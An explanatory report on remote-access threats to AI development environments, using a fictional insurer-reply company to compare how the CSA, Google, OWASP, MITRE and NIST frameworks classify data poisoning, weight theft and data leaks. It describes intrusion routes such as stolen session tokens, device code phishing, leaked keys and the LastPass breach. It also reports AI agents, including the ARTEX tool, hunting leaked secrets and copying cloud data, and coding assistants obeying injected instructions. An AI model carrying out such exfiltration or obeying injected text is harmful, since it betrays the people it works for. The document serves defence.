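# Data poisoning, model theft and data leaks through remote access to AI development environments

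## Remote AI development environments and the three risks

An AI development environment is the set of notebooks, code, computing clusters and data stores that people use to build an AI model, as opposed to the service through which customers later use it. Developers rarely work near the data and hardware, which are in a cloud provider's data centre. They log in over the internet from a laptop at home, so an intruder who takes over the laptop or the login can usually do whatever its owner could do.

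Such an intruder can cause three kinds of harm. Data poisoning means altering the data a model learns from so that the model behaves as the attacker wants or works badly. Model theft means copying a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, without permission. Anyone who has the weights file can run the model. Sensitive data disclosure means exposing confidential material, such as training records, customer data, keys or research plans, to someone not entitled to it. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists data exfiltration, model theft and data poisoning as major threats to AI data centres. One stolen login can make all three possible, though they do not all require the same permissions.

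### An example company

Larkfield is a fictional company that sells a model for drafting replies to insurance claims. It has 25 staff and 15 contractors. Ten of the contractors label and rate data, and the other five write code.

The company's main asset is its model. The weights take up 1 terabyte (TB), or about 500 billion numbers at two bytes each. Larkfield could not have afforded to train such a model from scratch, so it licensed a trained one from a larger developer and fine-tuned it, which means training it further on Larkfield's own examples. According to Google's *Secure AI Development Primer*, developers of large models often start this way because of the cost.

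The fine-tuning set has 100,000 records, each a claim letter with a good reply to it. At about 2 kilobytes a record, the set takes up about 200 megabytes, one five-thousandth the size of the model. Larkfield also holds customer records, which are the real claim files with names, addresses and medical details. Staff drew many of the fine-tuning examples from these files.

### One engineer's working day

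Ines, one of the 25 staff, works from home. Her laptop holds an editor, some of the company's code and a few sample files she downloaded last month and forgot to delete.

In the morning she signs in to the login service with a password and a code from her phone. The service gives her browser a session token, a stored credential that shows she has already logged in. Anyone who holds the token can use it until it expires or someone revokes it, unless the company has tied it to her device. A login service can also weigh the circumstances of a login. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) described a login service for the company's research clusters that applied risk-based checks to new sessions and detected unusual logins.

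Her traffic then passes through a gateway, the controlled entrance between the internet and the company's cloud network. Larkfield uses a virtual private network, an encrypted tunnel from the laptop. Guo and Tomlinson divide an AI data centre into four zones. The gateway belongs to the access zone, where outside connections arrive. The computing, data storage and management zones lie behind it, and administrators run the other zones from the management zone.

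Ines opens a notebook, a web page where she writes code in short pieces and runs each piece on a rented cloud machine. Notebooks can contain passwords that a hurried user typed in and left there. *Becoming the trainer*, Hawkins's account of attacks that IBM's security testers staged for clients, describes a notebook that held the password to an experiment tracker in plain text.

Ines needs the labels that the contractors finished yesterday. They are in the dataset store, a cloud storage area that holds the raw claim files, the cleaned versions and the fine-tuning set. She runs a script that removes duplicates, blanks out policy numbers and overwrites the old file with the result.

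Then she submits a training job. The training cluster, a group of machines with specialised chips, runs the job under its own account. The job fetches its code from the code repository, its data from the dataset store and the passwords it needs from the key store, a protected service for secrets. Every few hours it saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, to the checkpoint store, so that the whole run isn't lost if a machine breaks. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in the densest new data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. At Larkfield each checkpoint is another complete 1 TB copy of the model.

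In the afternoon Ines compares runs in the experiment tracker, which stores each run's settings, scores and saved files. She enters the best one in the model registry, the list of versions fit for release. She shuts the laptop at six, but the job keeps running all night and her session token may still work.

### Who else connects

Ines's access clearly counts as remote access. NIST's *remote access* glossary entry defines the term as access to an organisation's system by a user, or by "a process acting on behalf of a user", through an external network. Because it includes processes, the definition covers much that a list of employees would miss.

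Larkfield's ten labellers log in through a web portal, some from their own computers. Their job is to change training data, so the company cannot make their access read-only. Google gives the example of an insider who mislabels images for an abuse-detection model, on purpose or by mistake. People who rate a model's answers could do similar harm, because their ratings also become training data. The five contract programmers have access much like Ines's for a few months at a time, and someone has to remember to close their accounts afterwards.

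Some remote users are companies. A labelling platform, a hosted experiment tracker or a service that converts models between file formats may need its own key to Larkfield's storage, and that key works at any hour. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, part of a guide from a non-profit that publishes free security advice, lists conversion services among the collaborations that widen the attack surface. Automated jobs raise a similar problem. A script that rebuilds and retrains a model each night cannot approve a login prompt on a phone, so in many set-ups it carries a stored key.

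Coding assistants are the newest kind of remote user. These AI programs read files, write code and run commands on a laptop or in a notebook, often with the permissions of the person who started them. When Ines's assistant deletes a folder, the storage log may show only her name. An attacker can also hide instructions in text that a model reads as data, which is called prompt injection. If Ines's assistant follows those instructions, it does so with her permissions. Guo and Tomlinson class autonomous AI agents as insiders, alongside employees, contractors and administrators.

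Under the NIST definition, Ines's training job is not strictly remote access, because it reads from storage in the same cloud and crosses no external network. But she started it from her laptop at home, and an intruder on that laptop could start another. A defender who monitors only connections from outside will miss what these jobs read from storage.

### Permission to read and permission to write

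NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. In a remote environment, this requires write permission on the dataset store or on something that feeds data into it, so an intruder who can only read the fine-tuning set cannot poison it. Google distinguishes this direct poisoning from indirect poisoning, in which the attacker contaminates a source, such as a public web page, before anyone collects it. An indirect attacker needs no account at Larkfield, so controls on remote access do not prevent this kind of poisoning.

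To steal a model or leak data, an intruder needs read permission and a way to send the data out. In Hawkins's tests on SageMaker, Amazon's cloud service for training models, a tester with read-only access to SageMaker and the storage behind it could download a registered model. To replace the model with a tampered one, the tester needed write permission on the storage, but still only read permission on SageMaker. Hawkins altered the model file, not the training data, so this was model poisoning rather than data poisoning, but data poisoning also depends on write permission.

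| Part of the environment | What an intruder gains by reading | What an intruder gains by writing |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Session tokens, code, stray data files | Control of the owner's session |
| Dataset store | Customer and training records | Data poisoning |
| Checkpoint store and model registry | The weights | A tampered model in place of the real one |
| Experiment tracker | Research plans, and which model is best | False results |
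| Code repository | Methods, and any keys left in the code | Code that runs with a training job's permissions |
| Key store | Keys to everything else | Replacement keys, and locked-out users |

RAND, an American research institute, explains in its report on securing weights that the weights file is valuable to thieves because it holds the results of a developer's spending on data, algorithms and computing, and because a thief can use it with almost no restraint. Copying the file is different from model extraction, or distillation, in which an attacker sends a model many questions and trains an imitation on the answers. Guo and Tomlinson list extraction among the attacks that work through a model's prompts. The attacker uses the same access as customers and does not need to enter the development environment.

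Disclosure covers a wider range of material and can happen in more ways. In a later report, RAND points out that research know-how, unlike weights, is hard to keep in one place. It exists in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen, which someone could photograph with a phone.

Size also affects how long a theft takes. Larkfield's 1 TB model takes about 22 hours to send over a home connection that uploads 100 megabits a second, while the fine-tuning set takes 16 seconds. A cap on outgoing traffic that makes stealing the weights very slow therefore does almost nothing to protect the records.

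The distinction between reading and writing is less clear in a running system than in theory, because one permission can lead to another. Someone who can only read the key store may find a key that grants write access. Someone who can only edit the training code can do whatever a training job can do once the job runs that code; Hawkins describes a changed project file that a training system fetched and ran. Google adds that training across several machines has to send data over the network, so hostile model code can combine those network operations with file reading to steal data or credentials from inside the job. The people who could poison Larkfield's fine-tuning set therefore include everyone who can change the code or fetch the keys, as well as everyone with write permission on the store. Model theft can also leak data because, as OWASP notes, a stolen model may reveal some of the data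 that went into it.

Least privilege, the rule that each account gets only the access its task needs, is easiest to apply in terms of what each account has to read and write. A labeller at Larkfield has to read the letters in her queue and write labels for them. A training job has to read one dataset and write checkpoints. OWASP gives the example of application engineers who may have to work with the real training data but don't need to change it. None of these people or jobs needs to alter the raw claim files.

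### How this differs from ordinary software work

Ordinary software teams can keep real customer data in the live system and test with invented data. Model builders mostly need real data during development because a model learns from its data, and Larkfield's has to learn from real letters. According to OWASP, the relevant international standard, ISO 27002, covers the use of real data in development only in part. Its control on separating development from live systems suits ordinary software, where the sensitive data are in the live system, but in AI work they are typically in development. Ines's notebook contains real claimants' medical details months before any customer uses the model.

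The files are also far larger than in ordinary software development. Training reads vast amounts of data, so engineers keep the data close to the chips, and checkpoints add more copies of the weights. A software team would be suspicious if a terabyte left its code repository, but moving a terabyte between the cluster and storage is routine in training, so theft is harder to notice. Colleagues also cannot review a changed weights file line by line, as programmers review code. Google advises developers to treat a model as a program, because nobody can analyse that many numbers by hand and any change to them can have large and unpredictable effects.

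Researchers want broad access because they often do not know in advance which data or old checkpoints an experiment will need. In its 2024 post, OpenAI acknowledged the conflict between protecting unreleased weights and giving researchers enough access to be productive. Its measures included access grants that expired unless someone renewed them and approval by more than one person for access to storage that held weights. It also allowed exceptions, which it called vital in some cases, with other controls to compensate. A company of 40 will face the same conflict with fewer people to approve access.

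The most important difference between poisoned data and broken code is that poisoned data need not cause a crash. A mistake in ordinary code has a fair chance of failing a test or stopping the program, but a false label loads exactly as a true one does. Google notes that corrupt data can halt a training run if the program fails to read a file, but that it can also teach the model the wrong pattern. Google considers silent poisoning during training exceedingly difficult to detect.

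Suppose someone edits 100 of Larkfield's 100,000 replies so that they recommend one particular repair firm. The job finishes on time, the average scores in the tracker may hardly move, and Ines enters the new model in the registry. If a customer later complains about the repair firm, the cause could be poisoning, a bug in a labelling script or, less plausibly, what Guo and Tomlinson call silent data corruption, in which a defective chip produces wrong results unnoticed. To tell these apart, Ines would need an earlier copy of the dataset that she had reason to trust, but her cleaning script overwrites the old one every morning.

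## How security frameworks classify these risks

Companies usually start from a security framework instead of drawing up their own list of threats. A framework is a published list of threats, controls, or both. A control is any safeguard against a threat, such as a written rule or software. Frameworks help companies notice what they have overlooked and give customers and auditors a common set of questions.

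AI security frameworks from several organisations define data poisoning, model theft and sensitive data disclosure differently. A company that reads only one can overlook a risk that another describes clearly.

### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes guidance on cloud security, maintains the AI Controls Matrix (AICM), a spreadsheet of security controls for AI in the cloud. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026), version 1.1 contains 247 control objectives in 18 domains. It comes with a questionnaire of 320 questions and guidelines for implementers and auditors.

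According to Tripwire, a security company, labels on each control in the spreadsheet show whether it is specific to AI, who is responsible for it, which technical layer it protects, when in a model's life it applies, and which threats it addresses. The responsible party can be a cloud provider, a model provider, an application provider or a company that runs services between a model and an application. The Alliance defines a model provider as one that develops, trains and distributes models, including fine-tuned ones. Larkfield is therefore a model provider as well as an application provider, although it licensed its original model from someone else.

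ReversingLabs, another security company, explains that the Alliance cross-references every control against nine threat categories. Three of them are data poisoning, sensitive data disclosure and model theft. The other six are:

- model manipulation, such as prompt injection
- model failure, which includes software bugs, broken hardware and false answers
- an insecure supply chain, meaning flaws in software, models or data from outside
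- insecure apps and plugins that connect to the model
- denial of service, in which an attacker overloads the service so that nobody can use it
- loss of governance or compliance, meaning a breach of the law or of company policy

### The control on remote and home working

The AICM control most relevant to Ines's work is HRS-04, on remote and home working. It belongs to the human resources (HRS) domain, which also covers background checks and staff who leave. HRS-04 requires rules "to protect information accessed, processed or stored at remote sites and locations". The company must write down, approve, communicate and apply these rules, check how well they work, and review them at least once a year and after any significant change.

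The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) gives six measures for HRS-04 that apply to every kind of provider:

1. Staff connect through a virtual private network or another encrypted tunnel, with multi-factor authentication (a password plus a second proof of identity).
2. The company classifies its data, has people work on cloud platforms, and restricts or bans local copies of sensitive AI datasets.
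3. Each role gets its own access rights. The company also protects and updates users' devices and monitors them for unusual behaviour.
4. Remote staff get regular training in AI security, data handling and phishing.
5. The policy has a named owner and named approvers, and the company records each approval.
6. The company reviews the policy every year or when technology or regulation changes significantly.

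The guidelines also recommend that model providers run training and experiments in secure cloud environments, encrypt data in storage and on the network, and require strong authentication from remote developers. Providers should protect models, code and related intellectual property with strict role-based permissions and multi-factor authentication, and give remote collaborators written instructions for handling them.

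Larkfield meets the first shared measure, since Ines uses an encrypted tunnel and a code from her phone. It fails the second because she forgot sample files on her laptop. Whether the measures are enough also depends on settings the company chooses under HRS-04, such as how long a session token lasts.

HRS-04 and its eight measures deal much more with confidentiality than with tampering. None of the measures mentions unauthorised changes to training data, though role-based access would limit who could make them. A company could follow all eight and still let Ines's script overwrite the dataset every morning. The threat categories that the Alliance assigns to HRS-04 are listed in the threat columns of the spreadsheet and can't be reliably inferred from the control's title.

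HRS-04 is only one of many relevant controls. Open Security Architecture's third-party mapping, *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3*, matches HRS-04 in the previous version of the matrix to two controls in NIST's general catalogue of security controls, one on remote access and one on alternate work sites. A company that already meets those two probably meets much of HRS-04. For least privilege, the mapping lists eleven AICM controls, mostly from the identity and access domain, but not HRS-04.

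### How the Alliance defines the three risks

The nine categories come from *Large Language Model (LLM) Threats Taxonomy* (Burke, Capotondi et al., 2024), an earlier document by a working group of the Alliance. It aims to give the industry a shared vocabulary and takes most of its inspiration from the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy.

Burke and colleagues define data poisoning as manipulation of the data used to train a model, including both false records inserted by an attacker and errors and biases that were in the data from the start. NIST's 2025 definition requires an adversary. If a bug in a data-cleaning script scrambled a thousand labels, Burke and colleagues would classify the incident as data poisoning, but NIST would not.

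In the same document, sensitive data disclosure means unauthorised access to sensitive information that the service processes or stores, or the exposure or leakage of that information. The examples are personal information, proprietary data and confidential documents. The customer records in Larkfield's dataset store fit this definition.

Model theft means accessing or replicating a model without authorisation. Burke and colleagues put "distillation" beside the name of this category, so it covers both an intruder copying Larkfield's weights and a customer using the model's answers to imitate it.

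The definitions overlap because Burke and colleagues count model weights among a company's data assets, so copying them is model theft and arguably also disclosure of proprietary data. The overlap matters little, because they also sort the consequences of an attack into loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Theft and disclosure are both losses of confidentiality, while poisoning is a loss of integrity.

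### Google, OWASP, MITRE and NIST

Google's *Risks*, part of its Secure AI Framework (SAIF), describes fifteen risks. For each one, Google lists controls and says whether the model's creator, the company that builds a product on the model, or both are responsible for them. Larkfield is both a model creator and a product builder.

*0. AI Security Overview* describes OWASP's AI Exchange as more than 300 pages of free advice, which its contributors update continuously. The AI Exchange groups threats by where the attack happens: through the input to a running model, during development, or through ordinary security weaknesses in the live system.

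MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems, each with its own code. MITRE's *SAFEAI Full Report* describes a way to select controls by combining ATLAS with NIST's standards. NIST also has a taxonomy that defines attacks on machine learning and describes ways to reduce them.

The table compares the four frameworks' entries on the three risks. OWASP uses "development security" to mean ordinary protection of the development environment, such as encryption, staff screening and virus scanning on engineers' machines. It uses "confidential computing" to mean technical features that hide data and weights from the engineers, even while a job is using them.

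| Framework | Name of the risk | What it includes | Controls attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Data Poisoning | Changes to data before collection, in storage, or during training and tuning | Data sanitisation, integrity management, access control, inventory, secure tools |
| Google | Model Exfiltration | Copying a model, including through a taken-over insider account | Inventory, access control, secure tools |
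| Google | Model Reverse Engineering | Imitating a model from its inputs and answers | Application access management |
| Google | Sensitive Data Disclosure | Private data that comes out when someone queries the model | Privacy techniques, user data management, output checks |
| OWASP | Data poisoning | An attacker's changes to data in storage, in transit, at a supplier or through the live service | Development security, separate data areas, confidential computing, supplier checks, data quality checks |
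| OWASP | Direct development-time model leak | Theft of weights or model design from the development environment | Development security, separate data areas, confidential computing, supplier checks |
| OWASP | Development-time data leak | Theft or accidental leakage of training or test data | Development security, separate data areas, confidential computing |
| OWASP | Model exfiltration | An attack on the model through its inputs | OWASP's controls for input threats |
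| MITRE ATLAS | Poison Training Data | Tampering with training data | Selected through SAFE-AI |
| MITRE ATLAS | Exfiltration via ML Inference API | Information that an attacker draws out by querying the model, such as whether a record was in the training data | Selected through SAFE-AI |
| NIST taxonomy | Data poisoning | Training samples that an adversary inserts or modifies | Mitigations described with the attacks |

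### Where the classifications differ

The frameworks disagree most clearly on the meaning of "exfiltration". Google uses "Model Exfiltration" for copying the model itself, and its example is the leak of Meta's Llama model, which bypassed Meta's review of licence applications. OWASP uses the same term for an attack through the model's inputs, so people discussing model exfiltration may mean different attacks without realising it.

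The defences against copying a model by questioning it have little in common with the defences against stealing its checkpoints. Google lists only one control for Model Reverse Engineering, application access management, which includes limits on how many questions a user may ask. Such a limit would not stop an intruder who is already in the checkpoint store. Burke and colleagues put both attacks under model theft, so a company using their categories could limit customers' questions, record that it has a control against model theft, and leave its checkpoints open to every contractor.

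Google defines Sensitive Data Disclosure as disclosure through querying the model. An intruder who copies Larkfield's claim files straight from storage never queries the model, and none of Google's fifteen risks describes that theft. Google does recommend a control that would help. Its *Risk Self Assessment*, an online questionnaire, includes a question about whether a company can detect and prevent unauthorised reading or copying of its datasets. But Google lists that question under poisoning, model exfiltration and tampering with a model's source, so a privacy officer who looked only at Sensitive Data Disclosure would not see it.

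OWASP sorts threats by where they happen. It has one entry for training data that leaks from the development environment and another for data that an attacker extracts by querying the model. It has separate entries for model theft during development, from the live system and through inputs to the model, so a reader has to check all three to find every way a model can be stolen.

Sorting risks by where they occur also shows which controls work against a remote intruder. One of OWASP's controls against poisoning is to distort untrusted training data slightly, for example by adding noise, so that any hidden trigger in it stops working. This works against poisoned data from outside, but OWASP points out that it has no effect on an attacker who can reach the data after the distortion. An intruder with Ines's login could edit the finished file. OWASP suggests applying the distortion in a separate,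 trusted training environment.

The frameworks also differ in how they treat accidents. OWASP includes accidental leaks in its entry on training data, but considers accidental errors in that data to be outside the scope of security. MITRE ATLAS considers only intentional attacks, according to *Securing AI Systems*, a comparison by the data security company Immuta. An attack and a mistake can look alike at first, as with the repair firm in Larkfield's replies, so it would be unwise to let the choice of framework decide whether anyone investigates.

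The frameworks also differ in how they classify tampering with the model file itself, as Hawkins did in his tests. OWASP gives this its own entry, direct development-time model poisoning. Google includes it in Model Source Tampering, which also covers changes to code and software libraries. The nearest of the Alliance's nine categories is probably model manipulation, although Burke and colleagues illustrate it with prompt injection, not altered files.

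OWASP criticizes the standards for AI security as complex, inconsistent and incomplete. It presents its AI Exchange as the consensus of the field, and contributors to the Exchange do supply text for international standards. The conflicting uses of "model exfiltration" suggest that the field has not yet agreed on vocabulary.

### Classifying a stolen contractor login

Tomas, a contract programmer at Larkfield, finishes his contract on a Friday, and nobody closes his account. On Saturday, an intruder who has taken over his laptop finds a session token that still works. The intruder copies 2,000 customer claim files, downloads the latest model checkpoint and rewrites 100 replies in the fine-tuning set.

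The **Cloud Security Alliance** classifies the three actions as sensitive data disclosure, model theft and data poisoning. Its guidelines are the most specific about the cause, the open account. Control HRS-05, on returning company property, requires a company to disable a leaver's accounts, keys and tokens immediately, and HRS-06 requires it to decide who is responsible for doing so. Either step, done on Friday afternoon, would have kept the intruder out. Model providers should also have leavers certify that they hold no local copies of the company's assets. HRS-01 requires background checks on contractors, but one would not have helped here because Tomas did nothing wrong.

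If the intruder had struck on Thursday, while Tomas still worked there, the rules for leavers would not have helped. Larkfield would have had to rely on the HRS-04 measures, especially laptop protection and monitoring for unusual behaviour, and on the limits on what Tomas's role let him access.

Under **Google's** framework, the stolen checkpoint is Model Exfiltration, which explicitly includes theft by outsiders who take over privileged insider accounts. The rewritten replies are Data Poisoning. Google's example, in which a malicious or compromised insider submits poisoned question-and-answer pairs for tuning, is very close to Larkfield's case. The copied claim files have no obvious place on the list. Google recommends keeping an inventory of models and datasets, restricting access to them and making sure that nobody can alter them undetected. One question in the self-assessment is whether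 the company can detect, remove and repair malicious changes to its training data. Larkfield would have to answer no, because it keeps no earlier copy.

OWASP classifies all three actions as development-time threats. It recommends logging that can reveal suspicious changes to data, such as changes made outside office hours, which would fit the Saturday edits. It also recommends storing a hash of each record, which is a short code computed from the record's content, and regularly checking the records against the hashes. These checks would reveal any edited reply, unless the intruder could also change the stored hashes. Its third recommendation is to keep sensitive data in separate areas, open only to people who work with that data directly. If Tomas wrote only the code for the web portal, he did not need access to the claim files or the checkpoints.

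OWASP also describes how an intruder who has stolen a copy of the model can query it on their own machines to try to extract its training data, without the rate limits and monitoring that protect the live service. That leak would be an input attack, even though it began with a stolen login.

**MITRE and NIST.** The rewritten replies match the ATLAS technique Poison Training Data, and they meet NIST's definition of data poisoning because an adversary modified samples. The ATLAS technique for exfiltration through the inference API does not apply to Saturday's intrusion, because the intruder copied files without querying the model. These labels are mostly useful after the incident, when Larkfield has to describe it precisely to an insurer, an investigator or another company. To decide what to change, Larkfield would need a list of controls, and SAFE-AI is MITRE's method for choosing them.

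The frameworks from the Alliance, Google and OWASP would all lead Larkfield to tighten access and keep a reliable record of its data. Their differences matter most for the claim files and the forgotten account, and a company that started from Google's risk list alone might not have dealt with either.

### What the frameworks do not measure

A framework's contributors list a control for a threat because they judge that it helps, but the listing does not show how much. Google's two pages list different controls for copying a model. *Risks* gives three, and the self-assessment adds a fourth, integrity management. Integrity checks show whether someone has altered a file, so they would not detect a thief who only copies the weights.

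A company's answers to a questionnaire reveal little about how strong its protection is. In its self-assessment, Google asks whether a company has "robust" access controls, and two companies could both say yes even if one reviews its accounts every week and the other last did so two years ago. Google states that the self-assessment is for information only and does not replace professional advice. RAND's five security levels are closer to a measurement because they grade a developer's protection by how capable an attacker it can withstand.

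Companies can also mistake records for protection. OWASP warns that a bill of materials, which lists the data, software and other models that went into a model, blocks nothing until the company builds a check that reads it. Likewise, the policy approvals and annual reviews in HRS-04 give an auditor something to inspect but don't stop an intruder who has a working token.

Evidence that a framework reduces breaches would be hard to collect. A researcher would have to compare companies that follow it with similar companies that do not, and the adopters are probably already better funded and more careful. Companies may also never discover that someone has copied a file, so breach counts would be too low, perhaps most of all at companies with poor monitoring. Version 1.1 of the AICM dates from June 2026, which is too recent for such a comparison.

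Another of the Alliance's controls requires independent assessments at least once a year by people who did not build the system. Even if an assessor could find every policy in order at Larkfield in March, Tomas's account would still be open on the Saturday after he left.

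## How intruders get in through remote access

Tomas's token still worked, so the intruder who used his account did not have to defeat any of Larkfield's protections. Most routes into an AI development environment likewise involve getting a credential that the company issued and logging in with it. Hawkins began his tests with valid credentials and lists their usual sources: shared folders, internal wikis, employees' computers, public code sites, phishing and data from old breaches.

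How an intruder gets in determines what they can do at first and what the logs record. In the logs, a stolen session looks like an employee at work, and use of a leaked key looks like an automated job.

### A compromised laptop

An infostealer is malware that copies passwords, session tokens and keys from a device and sends them to an attacker. It typically arrives inside a pirated program, a fake update or an email attachment. On Ines's laptop it would find her browser's saved logins, her session token, any keys in her code folders and the sample files she forgot to delete.

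Ines's phone code would not protect her from a stolen session token, because she types the code only when she signs in. After that, her browser sends the token with every request, and the cloud services check only the token. If she signs in at nine and an infostealer copies the token at eleven, the intruder can load it into another browser and continue her session without entering a code. On many services a new password does not end that session, so someone also has to revoke the token.

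An intruder can also get a token without touching the laptop. *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes* (Hawkins and Thompson) describes a method called device code phishing. Some login services let a person approve a login on one device by typing a short code on another, which is convenient for a television or a command-line tool. The attacker starts such a login and persuades the victim to type in the code. The victim logs in on the genuine page and passes the second check, and the attacker's program receives the token.

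The breach of LastPass in 2022 shows how far an intruder can get from a home computer. LastPass sells a password manager, a program that keeps a customer's passwords in an encrypted vault. It is not an AI company, but the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, investigated the breach in detail and fined the company £1,228,283. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) gives the sequence:

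1. By 11 August 2022, an intruder had taken over a software developer's company laptop. The intruder followed the developer into the development environment, relying on a login that the developer had already completed with a second factor, and copied 14 of about 200 code repositories. These included an encrypted copy of the key that protected the backups of the customer database.
2. On 12 August, an intruder broke into the home computer of a senior engineer in the United States. The way in was Plex, a media streaming program that the engineer used privately, in a version with a known high-risk flaw.
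3. The intruder installed a keylogger, which records what a person types, and captured the engineer's master password. The engineer had linked a personal LastPass account to the work account, so one password opened both.
4. To get past the second factor, the intruder used a stolen trusted-device cookie, a small file that tells a login service that it has seen this device before.
5. The engineer's work vault held a cloud storage key and the key needed to decrypt the item copied in the first step. Only four senior engineers kept that decryption key in their vaults.
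6. Between 19 August and 22 September, the intruder copied the backups out of Amazon's cloud storage.

The ICO did not establish that one intruder carried out both break-ins. The stolen backups contained names, addresses and phone numbers, and the ICO counted 1,631,410 affected customers in the UK. It saw no evidence that anyone had read the contents of the vaults in unencrypted form.

After the first break-in, LastPass hired outside investigators, rebuilt the affected environment and replaced its cloud access keys between 16 and 18 August. Replacing the keys achieved little because the intruder could still read the engineer's vault, where the keys were stored, and exported its contents on 20 August.

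The first LastPass break-in would have been worse at Larkfield, which keeps its claim files and checkpoints in the development environment. An intruder might need only a programmer's login to reach them. LastPass says its own development environment held no customer data, so the intruder needed a second computer and three separate keys to reach any.

The LastPass logs show that an intruder using a stolen login can be hard to detect. In August, Amazon's monitoring service raised an alert because the developer's account had tried commands it had no permission to run. In the second break-in, the first alert, again for activity unusual for the account, came on 15 October, 23 days after the copying had ended. It went to a mailing list made up almost entirely of people from a sister company, and the security team did not learn of it until 2 November. A faster response would have let LastPass tell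 customers sooner, but it would not have prevented the theft.

Defenders should therefore look at what an account does after the login. An IP address in a new country is a useful warning, but the LastPass intruder used commercial VPN services to hide where the traffic came from, and an intruder who works through the victim's own laptop has the victim's usual address. Microsoft (2026) draws a similar lesson from a campaign of account takeovers it had followed since May 2026. The attackers changed web addresses and hosting companies quickly, but they repeatedly took over an account, made sure they could get back in, looked around, searched for interesting files and copied them, in that order. At Larkfield, a warning sign would be Ines's account listing every storage area when it normally opens one.

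### Keys left in code and notebooks

A stored key, such as one used by an automated job, usually works without a second factor. Programmers are supposed to have the program fetch the key from a key store, but some paste it into code or a notebook, and that code sometimes ends up on a public site such as GitHub.

In November 2026 Microsoft disclosed an attack that used one such key, described in Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026). An AI agent searched public GitHub, found the password of a business application, and logged in to Microsoft's cloud as that application. Five minutes after the search began, it was copying data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's key store. Some of its requests failed because they used the wrong version of the interface, but it corrected them about 28 seconds later without human help.

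The article attributes the five-minute case to ARTEX, an open-source program for testing a company's defences, in which a person sets a goal and AI agents plan and carry out the steps. Cybersecurity360's *Artex* disagrees, arguing that Microsoft attributed it to AI agents in general. The tool's name matters little to a defender, and Microsoft has seen ARTEX used in attacks. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used it to search GitHub for application passwords and then acted inside the victims' organisations. Microsoft's later post, *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026), names six groups that had abused the program.

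Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that the five-minute figure describes one observed case and is not an average. The time was counted from when the agent began searching, and the programmer might have published the key years earlier, so the case does not show how long a newly leaked key stays safe. It does show that once an attacker has found the key, a person who reads an alert, opens a ticket and waits for approval will be too late. In five minutes an intruder could easily copy Larkfield's fine-tuning set, though copying the model in that time would take a connection of about 27 gigabits a second.

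Leaked keys are common, and many still work years later. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked keys and so has a commercial interest in large numbers, counted 28.65 million new ones in public GitHub code during 2025, 34% more than in 2024. More than 64% of the keys it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked when it tested them again in January 2026. The second finding is more worrying for a small company, because the owners of most of those keys had not cancelled them in more than three years.

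Deleting a key from the code does not remove it from Git, the usual system for storing code, because Git keeps every earlier version. GitGuardian's researchers hid nine keys in a simulated repository, some of them in old versions and side branches, and set an ARTEX agent to examine it. The agent found eight of the nine in every run in which it investigated. One was an Amazon key that the researchers had deleted in the next version. The agent began looking within 13 seconds, even when the instructions did not mention keys. The model behind the agent refused to use the keys it found, so the test ended there.

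The nightly retraining script is the most likely source of a leak at Larkfield. Anyone who finds its key can read the fine-tuning set, write checkpoints and perhaps overwrite the data. The five contract programmers add to the risk, because people who work for several clients may copy useful code into their own accounts.

An intruder who logs in with a valid key won't set off alarms that count failed logins, but what they do next can be much easier to notice. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026), ARTEX does not hide its activity by default, and its bursts of varied requests and rapid retries stand out in logs. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said much the same of AI attack tools in general, but warned that future ones might be built for stealth. Larkfield's script makes the same few requests at the same hour every night,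 so any other use of its key should be easy to spot if someone has set an alarm for it.

### Services open to the internet

A notebook server runs whatever code a user types into it. If it has a public address and no password, anyone who finds it can run code on its machine and use that machine's permissions. For example, an engineer who cannot get the company's encrypted tunnel to work from a hotel might open the notebook to the whole internet for an evening and forget to close it. The machine will probably also contain credentials. Hawkins found that the machines that run training code frequently hold passwords for other parts of the environment, such as the experiment tracker and the main data stores.

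Attackers also look for the newer services that companies install around AI models. Cyber Security News' *Hackers Exploit AI Infrastructure to Steal API Keys* summarises Microsoft research on attacks against three of them: LiteLLM, a gateway that connects programs to AI models from different suppliers; RAGFlow, which finds documents for a model to draw on; and Kestra, which schedules automated work. The attackers got in by different means, but they generally went on to steal keys, set up ways to return, and use the machines to mine cryptocurrency or for other purposes. A gateway is a particularly good target because it has to hold the keys to all the services it connects to.

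A professionally run service can have the same weakness. In November 2026 Microsoft found a flaw in older versions of Azure API Management, a gateway product. Help Net Security's *Azure API Management vulnerability exploited to steal customers' secrets* (2026) reports that attackers had used it to steal credentials that customers had stored there, and that the victims included the Norwegian energy company Equinor. Microsoft fixed the flaw a day after finding it, but the stolen credentials continued to work until their owners replaced them. Norway's National Security Authority told every user of the product to assume their credentials had been stolen and replace them all.

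Evidence of this kind of intrusion is often in a different log from the one an investigator would check, or was never logged at all. Someone who opens a notebook that requires no login leaves no record with the login service. An intruder who steals a key from a gateway can use it to connect directly to the service behind it, so the gateway's log shows nothing after the theft. MLflow, a widely used experiment tracker, keeps the records that Hawkins relies on only if it is started with extra logging options. Cryptocurrency mining can be detected from busy processors and a larger bill, but a thief who wants the checkpoints has no reason to mine, so a normal bill is weak evidence that nothing was stolen.

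### Malicious packages

Programmers build software largely from packages, which are code that other people wrote and published. One package often requires others, so a project can easily end up with hundreds that nobody on the team chose. Packages run with the permissions of whoever installed them, so an attacker who slips hostile code into a popular one can turn it into an infostealer that developers install themselves. If a training job installs the package, the hostile code runs under the job's account on the cluster, where the data and checkpoints are.

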